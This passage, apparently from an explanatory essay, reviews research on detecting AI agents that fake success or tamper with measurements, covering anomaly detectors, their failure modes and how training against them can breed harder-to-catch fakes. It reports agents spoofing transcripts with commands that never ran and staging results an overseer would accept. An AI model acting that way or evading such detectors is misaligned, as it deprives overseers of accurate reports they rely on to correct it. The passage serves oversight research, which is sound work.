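Later studies use different tests, so their scores don't directly update those from 2023. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to detect when a model was reaching its answers in a different way. They trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned another. The detectors were given trusted examples of easy questions with correct answers, then had to sort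 harder questions with new names.

The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. It had seen the test questions without their labels, which suits an overseer who can learn from past failures but not one who has to catch the first failure. Detectors that hadn't seen the questions did modestly worse. No detector worked on every model and task, and on Llama many scores for non-arithmetic tasks were close to chance.

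Johnston and colleagues replaced an earlier version of the test, which used only one name per group, with one that used more. On most tasks the detectors then did worse, probably because they had been recognising the name rather than the faulty reasoning. An overseer could make the same mistake with real records if, for example, all the trusted ones came from the same month.

Two projects from 2026 try to make sure a detector has found what it was meant to find. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks separately for the model's assessment of whether a solution is correct and its prediction of whether the solution will score well. For the server agent, the two would be "the backup is good" and "the engineer will think the backup is good". The detector reads the model's activity just before the model answers a question about the solution, so it can't simply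 recognise an exploit the model has written.

*MechELK* (2026) locates patterns that seem to contain hidden knowledge and then checks whether they influence what the model expresses. This check reduced false positives by 34% compared with reading the patterns directly.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead tells the model during training how good the oversight is, from weak to strong. When people use the model, it is told to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This depends on the model generalizing correctly to an evaluator better than any in its training, which people can't fully check.

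### What looking inside the model requires

An internal detector could catch staging that looks real on every outside channel, which no secret probe can do. But it requires access to the model's internal activity. An AI company has this access for its own models, and so does anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. An engineer who rents an agent over the internet usually doesn't.

The engineer could instead train a separate model to predict the server's measurements from the agent's recorded actions, much as Roger and colleagues did with programs and stories. That works only if the record is accurate. A predictor that read the OpenAI agents' spoofed transcripts would have based its predictions on commands that never ran. Attaching the detector to the agent's own model partly avoids this problem, because that model chose the real command.

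The engineer also needs trusted examples, such as nights when a test restore succeeded or simple tasks that a person watched from start to finish. These examples have to resemble the difficult cases closely enough for the detector to work on those too. In the benchmarks, the trusted programs for function correctness had four lines or fewer, far shorter than the programs agents write now.

The main uncertainty is whether a detector works on new kinds of tampering. On the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues held back a quarter of the tampering-related actions from training, and the detectors did about as well on those as on the familiar ones. This is encouraging, but the same people had written all the actions by hand, so the new ones may not have been very different.

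In another test, they added a line to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and their best method failed. The classifier had apparently learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether someone was tampering, and a successful fake leaves no evidence. Retraining the whole model instead of adding a classifier brought the scores of some versions back to between 0.90 and 0.95. A capable agent would probably consider what its overseers will notice, so this failure could easily occur outside the laboratory.

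No one in the 2023 study tried to evade the detectors. Suppose a company trains an agent and throws out every apparent success that the detector flags. A fifth of the apparent successes in the diamond dataset's untrusted examples are fake. A detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags a third of the real successes would leave a set that is about 2% fake. But the remaining fakes are the ones the detector scores as most genuine, and continued training would reward the agent for producing more of them.

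Mahran adds a more general limit. If a detector gives different readings for two situations, the model must represent them differently, but if the readings are the same, the model may still distinguish the situations in a way the detector misses. So an alarm on the server agent would be a good reason to attempt a full restore that morning, but the lack of an alarm wouldn't be a good reason to skip one.
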